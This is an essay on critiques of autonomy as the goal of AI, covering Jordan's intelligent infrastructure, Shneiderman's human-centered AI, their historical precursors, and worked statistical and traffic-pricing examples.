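# Human-centered and intelligent-infrastructure critiques of autonomy as the goal of AI, 2018–2022

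## Autonomy as a goal of AI, and the older aim of extending human abilities

For most of its history, artificial intelligence (AI) research has aimed to build machines that pursue goals on their own. A smaller tradition, about as old, has aimed to build computers that make people more capable. Between 2018 and 2022, several well-known computer scientists, joined by economists and political theorists, revived that tradition and argued that the leaders of AI research were pursuing the wrong goal. Michael Jordan, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, asked the field to build "intelligent infrastructure", webs of computation and data that support human decisions. Ben Shneiderman, who studies human–computer interaction at the University of Maryland, proposed treating automation and human control as separate scales, so that a design could have much of both. In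 *How AI Fails Us* (2021), Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues argued that intelligence is social and that pursuing autonomy concentrates power.

### Basic terms

Automation means that a machine does all or part of a task that a person would otherwise do. A dishwasher, for example, automates washing up. Autonomy means that the machine also chooses and carries out its own actions towards a goal, without human direction along the way. A robot vacuum cleaner has a little autonomy, because it picks its own route around the furniture and returns to its charger when the battery runs low. A dishwasher has almost none, because it just runs the programme that somebody selects.

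Human control is a person's ability to set what a system does, adjust it while it runs, and stop or reverse it. For example, drivers using cruise control can set the speed, raise or lower it, and cancel cruise control by braking.

An agent is a system that perceives its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. In their textbook *Artificial Intelligence*, David Poole and Alan Mackworth count worms, dogs, companies and countries as agents, and even a thermostat, which senses the temperature and switches the heating on or off.

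Intelligence augmentation is the use of computation and data to extend human intelligence and creativity. For example, a search engine extends a person's memory when they look up a half-remembered song.

Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what people want it to pursue. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig give an example in *What Is AI?*, a section of the field's standard textbook. If a designer gives a self-driving car safety as its only goal, the car does best by never leaving the garage, because every trip carries some risk. The passenger wants to balance safety against arriving, and also wants a smooth ride and no needless annoyance to other drivers. It is hard to specify all of this in advance.

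### Autonomy as a stated goal

The plainest statement of autonomy as a goal comes from OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT. In its charter of April 2018, the company promised to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, and defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". By this definition, success means systems that need little human direction and do such work better than people. The Next Web (2018), in *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines*, said more bluntly that OpenAI wanted to make machines smarter than people. The charter also committed OpenAI to avoiding uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". Three years later, critics accused it of something close to this.

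OpenAI has since changed its wording. In *Our principles*, its chief executive, Altman (2026), restated the mission without the phrase about highly autonomous systems and wrote of giving people "more capability and agency", but kept the aim of "truly general AI".

Demis Hassabis, co-founder of DeepMind, the London laboratory that is now part of Google, took a two-step business plan to investors in 2010: "Step one: Solve intelligence. Step two: Use it to solve everything else." In a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) published, Hassabis explained that solving intelligence had meant building AGI. The slogan doesn't mention autonomy, but Siddarth and colleagues found it there because Hassabis imagined the intelligence itself solving everything else. Hassabis said in 2026 that he had wanted new tools to help the best scientists make faster progress. The critics also quoted a third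 motto, "Human-level AI", from Yann LeCun, who founded Facebook's AI laboratory. They granted that a commitment to autonomy is least visible in that motto, though they found it often elsewhere in LeCun's work. OpenAI's definition therefore provides most of the evidence that the laboratories said they wanted autonomy.

In *What Is AI?* Russell and Norvig describe the field as the study and construction of agents that do the right thing. They define a rational agent as one that acts to get the best outcome or, under uncertainty, the best expected outcome. They expect computer agents to "operate autonomously", among other things, and report that the rational-agent approach has prevailed for most of the field's history.

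### From cybernetics to the augmented architect

In 1948 the mathematician Norbert Wiener published *Cybernetics*, a study of control and communication in animals and machines. Its central idea was feedback, in which a system measures the result of each action and uses it to correct the next. Such a loop can include people as well as machines. In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon applied for funding for a summer study at Dartmouth College. Language Log's *The history of "artificial intelligence"* cites the Oxford English Dictionary for the claim that the term "artificial intelligence" first appeared in this application. The four conjectured that every feature of intelligence could be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it.

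McCarthy explained the name "artificial intelligence" decades later, in a review of a book of essays called *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*. He invented it partly to escape association with cybernetics. He thought cybernetics was misguided in concentrating on analog feedback, and he did not want to accept Wiener "as a guru" or have to argue with him. McCarthy also denied that the Dartmouth group set out to study people. Apart from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, he recalled, the participants cared about human behaviour only as a clue to effective ways of doing tasks. This is one founder's memory, written in reply to sociologists who irritated him, but it does mean that the founders of AI did not all share the goal of copying human beings.

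In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) instead proposed a close partnership in which people would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results, while computers did the routine work between decisions. He had some evidence for this division of labour from a log of his own working hours in the spring and summer of 1957. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time had gone on getting into a position to think. He spent hours plotting graphs whose meaning was obvious as soon as they were finished. When he compared six experiments on how well listeners understand speech against background noise, he found that no two experimenters had measured the noise in the same way. He spent several hours making the figures comparable, then saw the answer in a few seconds. He also noticed, with some embarrassment, that he had been choosing problems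 largely by whether the clerical work was feasible. Licklider had studied only his own work, and he said he hoped it was not typical.

Licklider distinguished symbiosis from the partly automated systems that were then spreading, especially in large computer-centred control systems. Their designers had tried to automate everything but fell short, leaving human operators to do what the machine could not feasibly do. He wrote that those operators were there "more to help than to be helped".

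Licklider did not think the partnership would last forever. He expected machines to eventually outdo the human brain at most of what people then regarded as theirs alone, and he readily conceded this. His case for symbiosis concerned the years before that. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would do little militarily significant thinking by themselves until 1980. Licklider reckoned this left about five years to develop symbiosis and fifteen to use it, though he added that "the 15 may be 10 or 500". He also qualified his statement that people would set the goals with the words "at least in the early years".

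Licklider also supported AI research. Around 1960 he told the Air Force's scientific advisers that the military was building large command and control systems without supporting the basic science behind them. ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, offered to set up and fund an office for that science if he would run it, and he counted AI among the fields worth funding. In his review, McCarthy credits Licklider with much of AI's good fortune in its early funding.

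Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, turned augmentation into a research programme. In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), he defined his subject as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it as far as that person needs to, and solve it. His example was an architect at a screen three feet across, designing a building for a steep hillside. The architect makes all the design decisions, while the computer, which Engelbart named the "clerk", redraws the view from any side, looks up catalogue data and keeps the working lists. When the architect asks whether sun glare from the windows will blind drivers on the road above, the clerk calculates that one window will reflect strongly onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings.

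Engelbart wanted to improve the whole system of a trained person, physical artifacts, the language in which the person frames a problem, and the methods used to work through it, rather than the computer alone. A better machine would do little for someone who had not learned new ways of working with it. He doubted that raw intelligence was what held people back, and saw room for gains in every other part of the system. He proposed that researchers start with computer programming, because better tools would make programmers more effective, and they could then build the next round of tools faster.

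### The 1997 debate on software agents

By the 1990s millions of people used computers with windows, icons and a mouse, and designers disagreed about how much the software should do without being asked. Shneiderman had coined the term "direct manipulation" in 1982 for interfaces in which people point at visible objects, see the effect within a tenth of a second, and can undo it. Pattie Maes led a group at the MIT Media Laboratory that built software agents, programs that learn a user's interests and act on the user's behalf. The two debated at conferences in January and March 1997, and a magazine printed excerpts as *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997).

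Maes argued that computing had outgrown direct manipulation. Twenty years earlier, one person had used one computer, and every file stayed where that person had put it. The World Wide Web, by contrast, was vast, unstructured and always changing, and many of its new users could not program a video recorder. People with more work than they can handle delegate some of it, and Maes expected computer users to do the same. One of her group's systems let a student tell an agent to sell a second-hand music CD within two months, asking $12 at first and accepting no less than $9. The agent then negotiated with other people's agents. In a written statement for the March debate, published with Shneiderman's reply in *Intelligent Software Agents vs. User-Controlled Direct Manipulation* (Maes, Shneiderman and Miller, 1997), she wrote that direct manipulation "will have to give way to some form of delegation".

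Shneiderman thought responsibility was the central issue. He argued that people who understand a display and can predict what it will do are willing to answer for the result, whereas an agent blurs who did what and takes away the satisfaction of having done the job. He also doubted that software could work out what users intend. His best example was a chart of 4,700 young offenders in Maryland that plotted the number of days until a decision on treatment against age. Officials had 25 days to decide, and the chart showed at a glance how often they took longer. Some odd lines of points that looked like a bug turned out to be young people from a single county whom police had brought in on the same day on the same drugs charge. Shneiderman said it was hard to see how anyone could program an agent to anticipate every pattern that the eye picks up in a tenth of a second.

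Both made concessions. Maes said that agents and direct manipulation complement each other, that she preferred to avoid the phrase "autonomous agents", and that users must be able to hand over tasks without ever feeling out of control. Shneiderman conceded "half a point" and welcomed adaptive software below the surface, like the algorithms that adjust a car's engine, as long as the driver could still predict what the car would do. An audience member complained that he had shown fine visualizations but no case of an agent doing badly. Shneiderman later gave a minor example involving his autofocus camera. Maes had teased him for using it, since she considered it a sort of agent, while a colleague was photographing the event with it. Nearly all the pictures came out blurred because the colleague did not know that the camera focused on whatever was in the middle of the frame.

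Maes thought she and Shneiderman disagreed mainly because they had different users in mind. Shneiderman designed for professionals with well-organized data, and Maes for untrained people who spent a few hours a week on the Web.

### The works of 2018–2022

Shneiderman later extended his side of that argument from interfaces to AI as a whole. The University of Maryland's *Shneiderman Proposes Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* presented his 2020 paper as offering an alternative to autonomous AI. When *The New York Times* profiled him that May, he liked the article but objected that it portrayed him as a critic of AI. He said he preferred to take positive positions.

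These critics all want systems that extend human abilities, and they don't measure progress by how self-sufficient or human-like a machine is. They do not reject automation. Shneiderman wants a great deal of it, and Siddarth and colleagues praised AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the structure of proteins, as a complement to medical research. But the critics focus on different subjects. Jordan writes about markets and whole societies, Shneiderman about the choices a designer makes for a product and its user, and the economists among them about wages and productivity. *How AI Fails Us*, which has seven authors, says "We disagree on many things" and adds that each of them is most enthusiastic about a different line of research. Stanford's institute, which helped to spread the label "human-centered", has given a platform to more than one side. Its calendar for November 2026 included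 a talk on how AI speeds up research inside OpenAI.

- **April 2018.** Michael Jordan posts the essay "Artificial Intelligence — The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet" on the blogging site Medium. In May Wright (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence*, recommends it to readers of the Computing Community Consortium, which speaks for American computing researchers.
- **March 2019.** Stanford University opens its Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, under the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and the philosopher John Etchemendy.
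- **July 2019.** The *Harvard Data Science Review* republishes Jordan's essay in its first issue, with replies from other researchers.
- **October 2019.** Shneiderman speaks at the Stanford institute. The announcement, Stanford HAI's *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2019), gives his goal as ensuring human control while increasing the level of automation.
- **2020.** Shneiderman publishes the paper "Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence: Reliable, Safe & Trustworthy".
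- **December 2021.** Divya Siddarth publishes *How AI Fails Us* at Harvard with six co-authors: Jordan, the economists Daron Acemoglu and Glen Weyl, the political theorist Danielle Allen, the sociologist James Evans, and Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI.
- **2022.** Shneiderman expands his programme into a book, *Human-Centered AI*. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson, also at Stanford, publishes "The Turing Trap", on the economic cost of building machines that imitate people.

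## Human-imitative AI, intelligence augmentation and intelligent infrastructure

Michael Jordan had worked for about three decades on machine learning, in which programs find patterns in data and use them to make predictions, when he posted "Artificial Intelligence — The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet" in April 2018. He argued that excitement and fear about an intelligence in silicon were distracting people from a duller but more urgent problem. Societies already made life-and-death decisions through huge systems of computers, people and data, but nobody had worked out principles for designing them. He compared this to the time before civil engineering, when people built bridges and some of them collapsed. The revolution he said had not yet happened was the creation of a new branch of engineering for such systems.

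### White spots on a scan

His main example comes from his own family, and Conversable Economist's *Is AI Just Recycled Intelligence, Which Needs Economics to Help It Along?* (2019) reprints it in full. Fourteen years earlier, when his wife was pregnant, a geneticist pointed out white spots around the heart of the fetus on the ultrasound. She told the couple that the spots were markers for Down syndrome and that their risk was now 1 in 20. They could find out for certain through amniocentesis, in which a doctor draws fluid from the womb with a needle, but about 1 in 300 of these procedures killed the fetus.

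Jordan traced the figures to a British study from a decade earlier, which had established the spots, a build-up of calcium, as a predictor of Down syndrome. But the scanner at his wife's hospital had a few hundred more pixels per square inch than the one in the study, so he suspected that it was picking up specks of noise. When he told the geneticist, she said this explained why Down syndrome diagnoses had gone up a few years before, when the new machine arrived. The couple turned down the amniocentesis and had a healthy girl.

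Bayes' rule shows how much a change of scanner can matter. It gives the probability of a condition D once a marker M has appeared:

P(D | M) = P(M | D) × P(D) / [P(M | D) × P(D) + P(M | not D) × P(not D)]

Here P(D) is the risk before the scan, and P(M | D) is the share of affected fetuses that show the marker. Jordan did not publish figures for this step, so the ones below are invented. Suppose that 1 fetus in 400 has Down syndrome, and that the older scanner shows spots in 20 per cent of affected fetuses and 1 per cent of the others. Suppose also that the sharper scanner adds false spots to 5 per cent of all scans, whatever the condition of the fetus. In 40,000 pregnancies the two scanners would give these results:

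| | Older scanner | Sharper scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Affected fetuses with spots | 20 of 100 | 24 of 100 |
| Unaffected fetuses with spots | 399 of 39,900 | about 2,374 of 39,900 |
| Risk of Down syndrome, given spots | about 1 in 21 | about 1 in 100 |
| Fetuses lost if every couple shown spots has amniocentesis | 1 or 2 | about 8 |

With the older scanner, the spots raise the risk from 1 in 400 to about 1 in 21, close to what the geneticist quoted, but with the sharper one they raise it only to about 1 in 100. That is still higher than the test's 1 in 300 risk of losing the fetus, so some couples might choose the test anyway.

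The story is weak evidence about real hospitals. The healthy birth proves little, since even at a risk of 1 in 20, nineteen out of twenty such pregnancies would turn out the same way. Nobody in the story compared the spots with later births. Jordan's belief that many thousands of people worldwide had received the same diagnosis that day, and that a number of babies had died needlessly, rested on a back-of-the-envelope calculation. The story works much better as an illustration of how a figure can be right for one machine and wrong for another.

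Jordan blamed the medical system as a whole for this, not any one person or machine. The British researchers may well have been right about their scanner, the geneticist passed on what they had found, and the new scanner took sharper pictures. The error arose when hospitals applied a figure from one machine to scans from another without checking that it still held. Database researchers call the missing information "provenance": where the data arose, what people inferred from them, and how relevant those inferences are to the case at hand.

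A cleverer machine alone would not have fixed this. A program that read scans better than any geneticist would still have quoted 1 in 20 if its makers had given it only the British figure. A clever enough machine could have found the fault by reasoning as Jordan did, but he also needed the study and the specifications of both scanners, and the geneticist's memory of when diagnoses rose made his guess convincing. This investigation helped one couple. To help everyone else, somebody had to attach the scanner's details to the risk figure and report later births back to the clinics using it.

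Jordan was still making this point in *Intelligence is collective, not artificial* (May 2026), a long interview with Machine Learning Street Talk. He said that if a doctor quotes the survival rate for an operation and then mentions that the data are ten years old, the confidence interval (the range that probably contains the true rate) should widen. In standard statistics it doesn't, because the method takes the data as given.

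Jordan's own research group ran into a similar problem with AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein program. The group wanted to know whether proteins with loose, fluctuating strands were more likely to undergo phosphorylation, a chemical change that cells use to switch proteins on and off. Laboratories had measured too few structures to settle the question. Using AlphaFold's 200 million predicted structures, the group got a very precise answer that was far from the true one. Jordan suspects that AlphaFold was trained on few proteins of this sort because they are hard to crystallize. He admires AlphaFold and considers it accurate overall, but he worries that scientists mostly ask about things at the edge of knowledge, where such a model has the least data and gives no warning.

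The group's remedy, called prediction-powered inference, uses a few laboratory measurements to correct a great many predictions. For a simple proportion, the formula is:

estimate = average prediction + average of (measurement − prediction)

The first average covers all the predictions, and the second covers only the cases that a laboratory has checked. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the predictions put the share of proteins with some feature at 30 per cent, with almost no margin of error because there are so many predictions. A laboratory checks 1,000 proteins, disagrees with the predictions on 100 of them, and finds that the predictions overstate the share by 6 percentage points. The corrected estimate is 24 per cent, give or take about 1.9 points. The laboratory results alone would also give 24 per cent, but with a margin of about 2.6 points. The predictions therefore make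 the estimate more precise, as long as there are laboratory measurements to correct them.

### Three aims and some hard cases

Jordan's essay distinguishes three aims. Human-imitative AI is his name for the 1950s ambition to build a machine that has human-level intelligence and seems to be one of us, at least mentally. Intelligence augmentation (IA) is the tradition of Licklider and Engelbart. Intelligent infrastructure (II) is a society-wide web of computation, data and physical things that supports human decisions and exchange. A medical system that kept track of scanners and risk figures would be an example of II.

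He also thought the name "AI" was being applied to the wrong work. The products people called AI in 2018, such as fraud detection and shopping recommendations, had grown out of statistics, pattern recognition and control theory. Those fields were much closer to Norbert Wiener's cybernetics than to the research on reasoning for which John McCarthy had coined the name.

Jordan's standard example of augmentation is the search engine. In *What Is AI?*, a conversation recorded in June 2021, he told the psychologist Stephen Hanson that he could never remember the capital of Afghanistan and that search extended his memory. But at scale, a search engine also affects which shops find customers and which newspapers find readers, which makes it infrastructure too, whether or not anyone designed it as such.

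Machine translation is harder to classify. Jordan counts it as intelligence augmentation because it lets people communicate with others whose language they don't speak, and that is plainly right for a traveller reading a foreign menu. But an agency that lays off its translators uses the same program to replace people. The researchers who built it may have measured their progress by how close it came to a human translator, as they would in human-imitative AI.

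A coding agent fits all three descriptions. It is a program that takes a request such as "fix this bug", edits the code, runs the tests and tries again until they pass. It does the job of a junior programmer and helps a senior one, who checks the results, get more done. When thousands of these agents contribute to software that other companies depend on, someone has to track where the code came from and who has checked it, which is an infrastructure problem much like the one with the scanners.

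The three labels therefore describe what people want from a system and how they use it, rather than types of technology. They also leave out machines that outperform people without seeming human. OpenAI's 2018 definition of artificial general intelligence, for example, did not require any resemblance to people, so Jordan's objections to imitation don't apply to it. His argument that infrastructure needs work of its own does not depend on resemblance, and can also be made against OpenAI's goal.

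To show what such work would involve, Jordan listed technical problems that were not central to human-imitative research. Knowledge in a large system is spread across many places, changes quickly and is inconsistent. Two hospitals may hold different records of one patient's allergies, for example, and a doctor may have to act before anyone has reconciled them. Engineers must divide the work between devices near the patient, for decisions that have to happen at once, and distant data centres, for those that need more computing power. Systems have plenty of data about a few people but very little about most, so averages are a poor guide to someone with a rare disease. The organizations that hold the data need ways to share it, though they may be competitors or answer to different authorities. People also need a reason to take part, so Jordan wanted engineers to build in incentives and prices,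 an idea he later developed further than the others.

### Neither sufficient nor necessary

Jordan's main argument is that researchers should work on augmentation and infrastructure directly and not wait for human-imitative AI to deliver them. It has four premises:

- Societies urgently need better augmentation and infrastructure.
- Success at human-imitative AI would not be sufficient to provide them.
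- Success at human-imitative AI is not necessary to provide them.
- Human-imitative AI is a long way off.

The conclusion does not logically depend on the claim that human-level machines are far off, but it is less persuasive without it, because someone who expected such machines within a few years might reasonably decide to wait.

Jordan used self-driving cars to illustrate why imitating human intelligence would not be sufficient. If every car had a program that drove exactly as well as a careful person, the cars would still crowd onto the same roads at the same hour, each relying on predictions of what the others would do. Jordan expected a good transport system to look more like air traffic control, though far more complex, with a network informing each vehicle's decisions. In 2026 he called putting a superintelligence behind the wheel a "dumb way to think about technology".

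Jordan's argument is convincing about congestion but less so about driving. Waymo, a sister company of Google, has carried paying passengers with nobody at the wheel since 2020, on ordinary roads and without anything like air traffic control. Jordan had expected driverless cars to depend more on that sort of coordination. Waymo achieved this with laser sensors, detailed maps and remote staff who can advise the cars, rather than by copying people.

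The example also explains why Jordan dislikes the word "autonomy", which he told Hanson bothered him more than "intelligence" did. To him it sounded like a child on a bicycle boasting "look Ma no hands". He expected chaos if engineers built planes that each decided for themselves what to do, and he wanted machines that "communicate and cooperate". Hanson suggested that cars could negotiate with one another for space on the road, but then conceded that cars in such a network would no longer be autonomous. The concession was unnecessary, because a car that negotiates with others can still choose its own actions towards a goal without human direction. Jordan objects to machines that act in isolation, and an engineer could meet that objection while still giving machines a great deal of autonomy in the ordinary sense.

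Jordan drew on history to argue that human-imitative AI is unnecessary. Civil and chemical engineering did not begin with attempts to build an artificial bricklayer or an artificial chemist who would design the factories. When Jordan visited Amazon in about 2000, the company was using random forests, which combine the answers of many simple decision trees, to predict such things as whether a ship would be late in the Indian Ocean. The method did not imitate a person, but it helped to run a supply chain that no person could have grasped as a whole.

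So useful infrastructure doesn't require human-level AI, but few people claim that it does. Jordan's opponents think human-level AI is the best route to it, and his historical argument is much weaker against that view. Chemists in 1900 had no means of building an artificial chemist, so the fact that they didn't try tells us little about whether it would have been a good idea.

Demis Hassabis's slogan about solving intelligence first sums up the case for that route. Designing a medical data system is intellectual work, so a machine that could do any intellectual work could design one, probably faster than a committee. Jordan wrote that people are bad at some kinds of reasoning and did not evolve to make decisions on the scale of a modern society, so they are an odd model for the job. He expected defenders to say that a machine could correct human faults as well as copy human strengths, and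 he dismissed this as science fiction. He told Hanson that Hassabis's slogan was "just so wrong on so many levels".

Calling an argument science fiction does not refute it, but Jordan's own ultrasound example supports a better answer. The clinic mainly lacked information rather than intelligence. It had no record of which scanner had produced the risk figure and no count of how the pregnancies ended. A very capable machine might draft a standard for recording both in an afternoon, but rival hospitals would still have to adopt it, somebody would have to pay for it, and reasoning cannot recover a measurement that nobody took. The disagreement is about how much of the difficulty in medicine, transport or finance lies in hard thinking and how much in collecting facts and getting people to agree. If it is mostly hard thinking, Hassabis's order of work makes sense.

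Hanson pressed Jordan on what DeepMind had achieved by trying to solve intelligence. Jordan called the company's game-playing programs a "parlour trick" with beautiful mathematics underneath. When Hanson brought up protein folding, Jordan agreed that DeepMind's work was a real contribution, though not a complete solution, and said he would be happy if the company did more of the same. But he refused to call it AI, describing it as optimization and biological knowledge combined by good engineers. AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-folding program, fits both men's positions. DeepMind built it by attacking one scientific problem directly, as Jordan recommends, but the company existed and had the money and staff for the project because its founders had set out to solve intelligence.

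### Eleven commentaries and a rebuttal

The *Harvard Data Science Review* printed eleven commentaries with the essay, including ones by Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, and Brendan McCord, who had led work on the Pentagon's first AI strategy. Barbara Grosz, a Harvard computer scientist who has worked on AI since the 1970s, endorsed Jordan's main call, for an engineering discipline and for systems that work as their makers claim, in *Some Reflections on Michael Jordan's article* (Grosz, 2019). She also agreed that many people had confused engineering with the attempt to understand intelligence, but she found his account incomplete, both as history and as a description of the engineering.

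In his commentary *Why Artificial Intelligence May Not Be as Useful or as Challenging as Artificial Stupidity*, the MIT financial economist Andrew Lo considered the foolish things that people predictably do with money, such as selling everything in a panic. An adviser who could see the panic coming might talk the client out of it. This blurs Jordan's distinction between human-imitative AI and intelligence augmentation, because a faithful imitation of a person, faults included, is what would augment one. Jordan's rejoinder, which was mostly about economics, contains a reason for doubt. He thought it absurd to expect companies to collect enough data to know what people want from moment to moment, and he didn't want them to try.

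In the most damaging commentary on Jordan's scheme, *Comments on Michael Jordan's Essay* (2019), the Stanford statistician David Donoho argued that much of what people called AI was "recycled intelligence". People record their actions on a task, and a program reuses the records to make new decisions. The program may do as well as people or better, since it never gets tired or acts on impulse. Donoho denied that this augments anyone, because it adds nothing to what humans can do. He also thought it risky, since recycled answers can be systematically wrong. Conversable Economist reports his example of the spellchecker, which is as likely to introduce a memorable mistake as to remove one when the user is an excellent and careful speller.

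If Donoho is right, Jordan's list of examples of intelligence augmentation includes too much, because a translation program that learned from human translations reuses the work of translators. But Jordan's definition is about the abilities of individuals, and such a program greatly extends what a person with one language can do, even though it adds nothing to what humanity can do. In 2021 Jordan himself came close to Donoho's view when he told Hanson that current systems "just mimic" humans in different contexts.

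Hanson, who runs a brain-imaging centre at Rutgers University, told a story that counts against them both. Gerald Tesauro, a researcher at IBM, trained a neural network on examples from his own backgammon games. Hanson asked him what would happen when the program met a better player than Tesauro. Tesauro later had two networks play each other for about a month, then wrote to Hanson that the program was beating him and he didn't know how. A program that only repeated Tesauro's moves would have had trouble beating him.

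By then Hanson had published a rebuttal to Jordan's essay titled "AI: Nope, the revolution is here and this time it is the real thing". His best evidence in the conversation, and the clearest point either of them made, was machine translation. At a conference in about 2017, he had seen Google researchers present a system with remarkable results. When he asked how they dealt with syntax, they told him they didn't know much about that and were not really working with a linguist. Hanson found this frightening, but the system worked. Jordan replied that he didn't think it would succeed in the real world. "But it has!" Hanson said, pointing out that people used it all the time. Jordan moved on to the business models of Google and Amazon.

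Jordan and Hanson also disagreed about where the success of neural networks came from. These networks learn mostly by backpropagation, which calculates how much each connection contributed to an error so that the program can adjust that connection. David Rumelhart, a psychologist both men had known, made the method famous in the 1980s. Jordan pointed out that control theorists with no interest in brains had used the same mathematics in the 1960s. Hanson did not dispute this history, but he thought it mattered that Rumelhart had come from a completely different direction and that the result had scaled up so well. The earlier work in control theory supports Jordan's view that engineering, not the study of minds, produced the useful methods. It doesn't show that the study of minds was useless, since Rumelhart was thinking about minds when he rediscovered the method.

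Jordan was happy to leave the workings of large networks to others and cared more about what happens when people with competing interests use them. Despite his confident title, Hanson did not expect a network with trillions of connections to suddenly become intelligent. He thought the field would "slide off the cliff at some point" and might suffer another backlash.

### Jordan's forecast in 2026

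Jordan also predicted in the 2018 essay that augmentation would remain essential, because for the foreseeable future computers would not match people's ability to "reason abstractly about real-world situations". He was blunter two months later in *The New York Times*, saying "There is no real intelligence there" and that trusting brute-force algorithms too much was misplaced faith (Lohr, 2018, *Is There a Smarter Path to Artificial Intelligence?*).

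His view changed little as the systems improved. He opened a conference in Paris where, according to HEC Paris' *Are We All Wrong About AI?*, academics judged that AI was still far from surpassing human intelligence and that generative models would not get it there. In the May 2026 interview he granted that gradient descent, the step-by-step reduction of error by which neural networks learn, had worked better at massive scale than anyone had imagined. He expected AI to make mathematicians faster without replacing them, and he considered self-improving AI science fiction.

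Jordan acknowledged some success in human-imitative AI. He recalled that when language models began to produce fluent text, people said researchers had solved the old problem of AI. He agreed that in some ways they had, if the problem is defined as narrowly as the Turing test, which a machine passes when a judge cannot tell its written conversation from a person's. He described such systems as human cleverness in a new package and said they might become cleverer still, but he expected them always to miss some of what people know only in the moment.

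This counts against the premise that human-imitative AI is a long way off. The essay had described the aim as a machine that seems to be one of us, at least mentally, and the Turing test measures whether a machine seems that way. By Jordan's own account, part of what he had expected only in the distant future arrived within about eight years.

His forecast, however, was about reasoning, where he still saw a gap. He said that people discount an old figure almost effortlessly and allow for what others around them will do. He thought that language models did basically none of this, because their builders train them to predict the next word without considering uncertainty. He described no experiment to support this, and how a model is trained does not show what it can do afterwards. He had made a similar judgement in 2021, when he doubted that a translation system built without linguists would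 succeed and Hanson pointed out that one already had.

Jordan's claim about self-improvement, that it "just feels like a metaphor", was weaker still. By November 2026 Stanford's institute was advertising a talk on how AI speeds up research inside OpenAI, which sounds more literal. Jordan also said that he didn't see self-improvement getting out of control, and faster research does not settle whether he was right about that.

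Two parts of his 2018 case depend on the forecast that human-level reasoning is a long way off: much of his reason for not waiting for it, and his reason for thinking that augmentation would remain essential. If machines can reason about decisions as well as people can, the argument for keeping people in charge needs other grounds, such as responsibility or the value of deciding for oneself.

The claim that clever machines are not sufficient does not depend on a forecast. Whether white spots on a prenatal scan mean a risk of 1 in 20 or 1 in 100 depends on which scanner took the picture and on what happened in other pregnancies. A machine can work out the risk only if someone has kept those records. People can also build useful infrastructure without human-level AI, as Amazon did with its ships.

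Jordan now puts less weight on what machines cannot do. When superintelligence came up in the May interview, he said, "Whether it's even true or not, it's worth not even thinking about it." That is hard to defend from someone who wants engineers to plan for whole societies, since a bridge builder would want to know if traffic might soon double. In *A Collectivist, Economic Perspective on AI*, Jordan (2025) made a sounder objection, that taking human cognition as the baseline ignores how much of human intelligence is social and cultural in origin. He asked for designs that treat social welfare as a goal from the start. His objection would hold even if a machine could out-reason any single person, because the intelligence he now has in mind belongs to groups of people and the ways they deal with one another, with markets as his favourite example.

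## Markets as a model of intelligence

Jordan proposed markets as an alternative to the single intelligent machine in "Dr. AI or: How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Economics", his July 2019 rejoinder to the eleven commentaries in the *Harvard Data Science Review*. He argued that a market is already an intelligent system, and that people who want to build useful AI should study how markets work as well as how brains do. The Conversable Economist blog recommended the rejoinder to economists in particular.

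### A Martian looks at the food supply

Jordan asks the reader to imagine a Martian studying the Earth from a distance, looking for intelligence. The Martian has no special reason to start with brains, and could reasonably call a large city's food supply intelligent. Roughly the right food arrives every day. Bakers have flour and restaurants have fish, even when a harvest has failed somewhere or a bridge has closed. Nobody plans the whole supply. Each farmer, haulier and shopkeeper deals with a few others and watches prices, and cities have fed themselves this way for centuries.

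This argument relies on a definition of intelligence by results, under which a system is intelligent if it keeps solving a hard problem as conditions change, whatever its parts are and whether or not any of them understands the whole. People who judge a chess program by its moves use a similar definition. It is broad enough to include the immune system and probably evolution. Unlike the agents in AI textbooks, a market has no goal. Farmers and shopkeepers have goals, but feeding the city is a goal that the Martian attributes to the food supply as a whole.

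### A thousand drivers and two roads

Most recommendation systems predict what one person would like. That works for films, since a million people can watch the same one, but it works badly for anything scarce, such as road space. Jordan gave the example of an app that recommends the same route to everybody.

Suppose 1,000 drivers cross a city each morning. The highway takes 20 + n/50 minutes when n cars use it, and a side road always takes 35 minutes.

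| | Cars on the highway | Highway time | Average time for all drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The app sends everyone to the highway | 1,000 | 40 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Each driver chooses freely | 750 | 35 minutes | 35 minutes |
| Best split | 375 | 27.5 minutes | about 32 minutes |

Each of the app's predictions is correct on its own, because an empty highway is 15 minutes faster than the side road. But if everyone follows the advice, the highway becomes the slower route. Drivers then leave it until 750 remain and both roads take 35 minutes. At that point nobody can save time by switching, and drivers do no better than they would without the highway.

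The drivers could do better because each car on the highway delays every other car on it by a fiftieth of a minute. With 375 cars on the highway, one more would delay the others by a total of 7.5 minutes, exactly the time its driver would save by leaving the side road. Beyond this point, the others lose more time than the driver gains. A charge worth 7.5 minutes makes drivers take the delay into account. The 27.5-minute highway trip plus the charge is then equivalent to the side road trip, so drivers have no reason to switch roads.

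An app could calculate this split without charging anyone, but it would have to choose which 375 drivers get the faster road, which every driver wants. It couldn't tell from their past journeys whose child is ill this morning. A price lets drivers act on such knowledge without explaining themselves. Friedrich Hayek made much the same argument against central economic planning in 1945. Jordan applied it to the technology companies in his May 2026 interview with Machine Learning Street Talk, saying that no amount of data would let them know what a passer-by in Copenhagen was about to buy.

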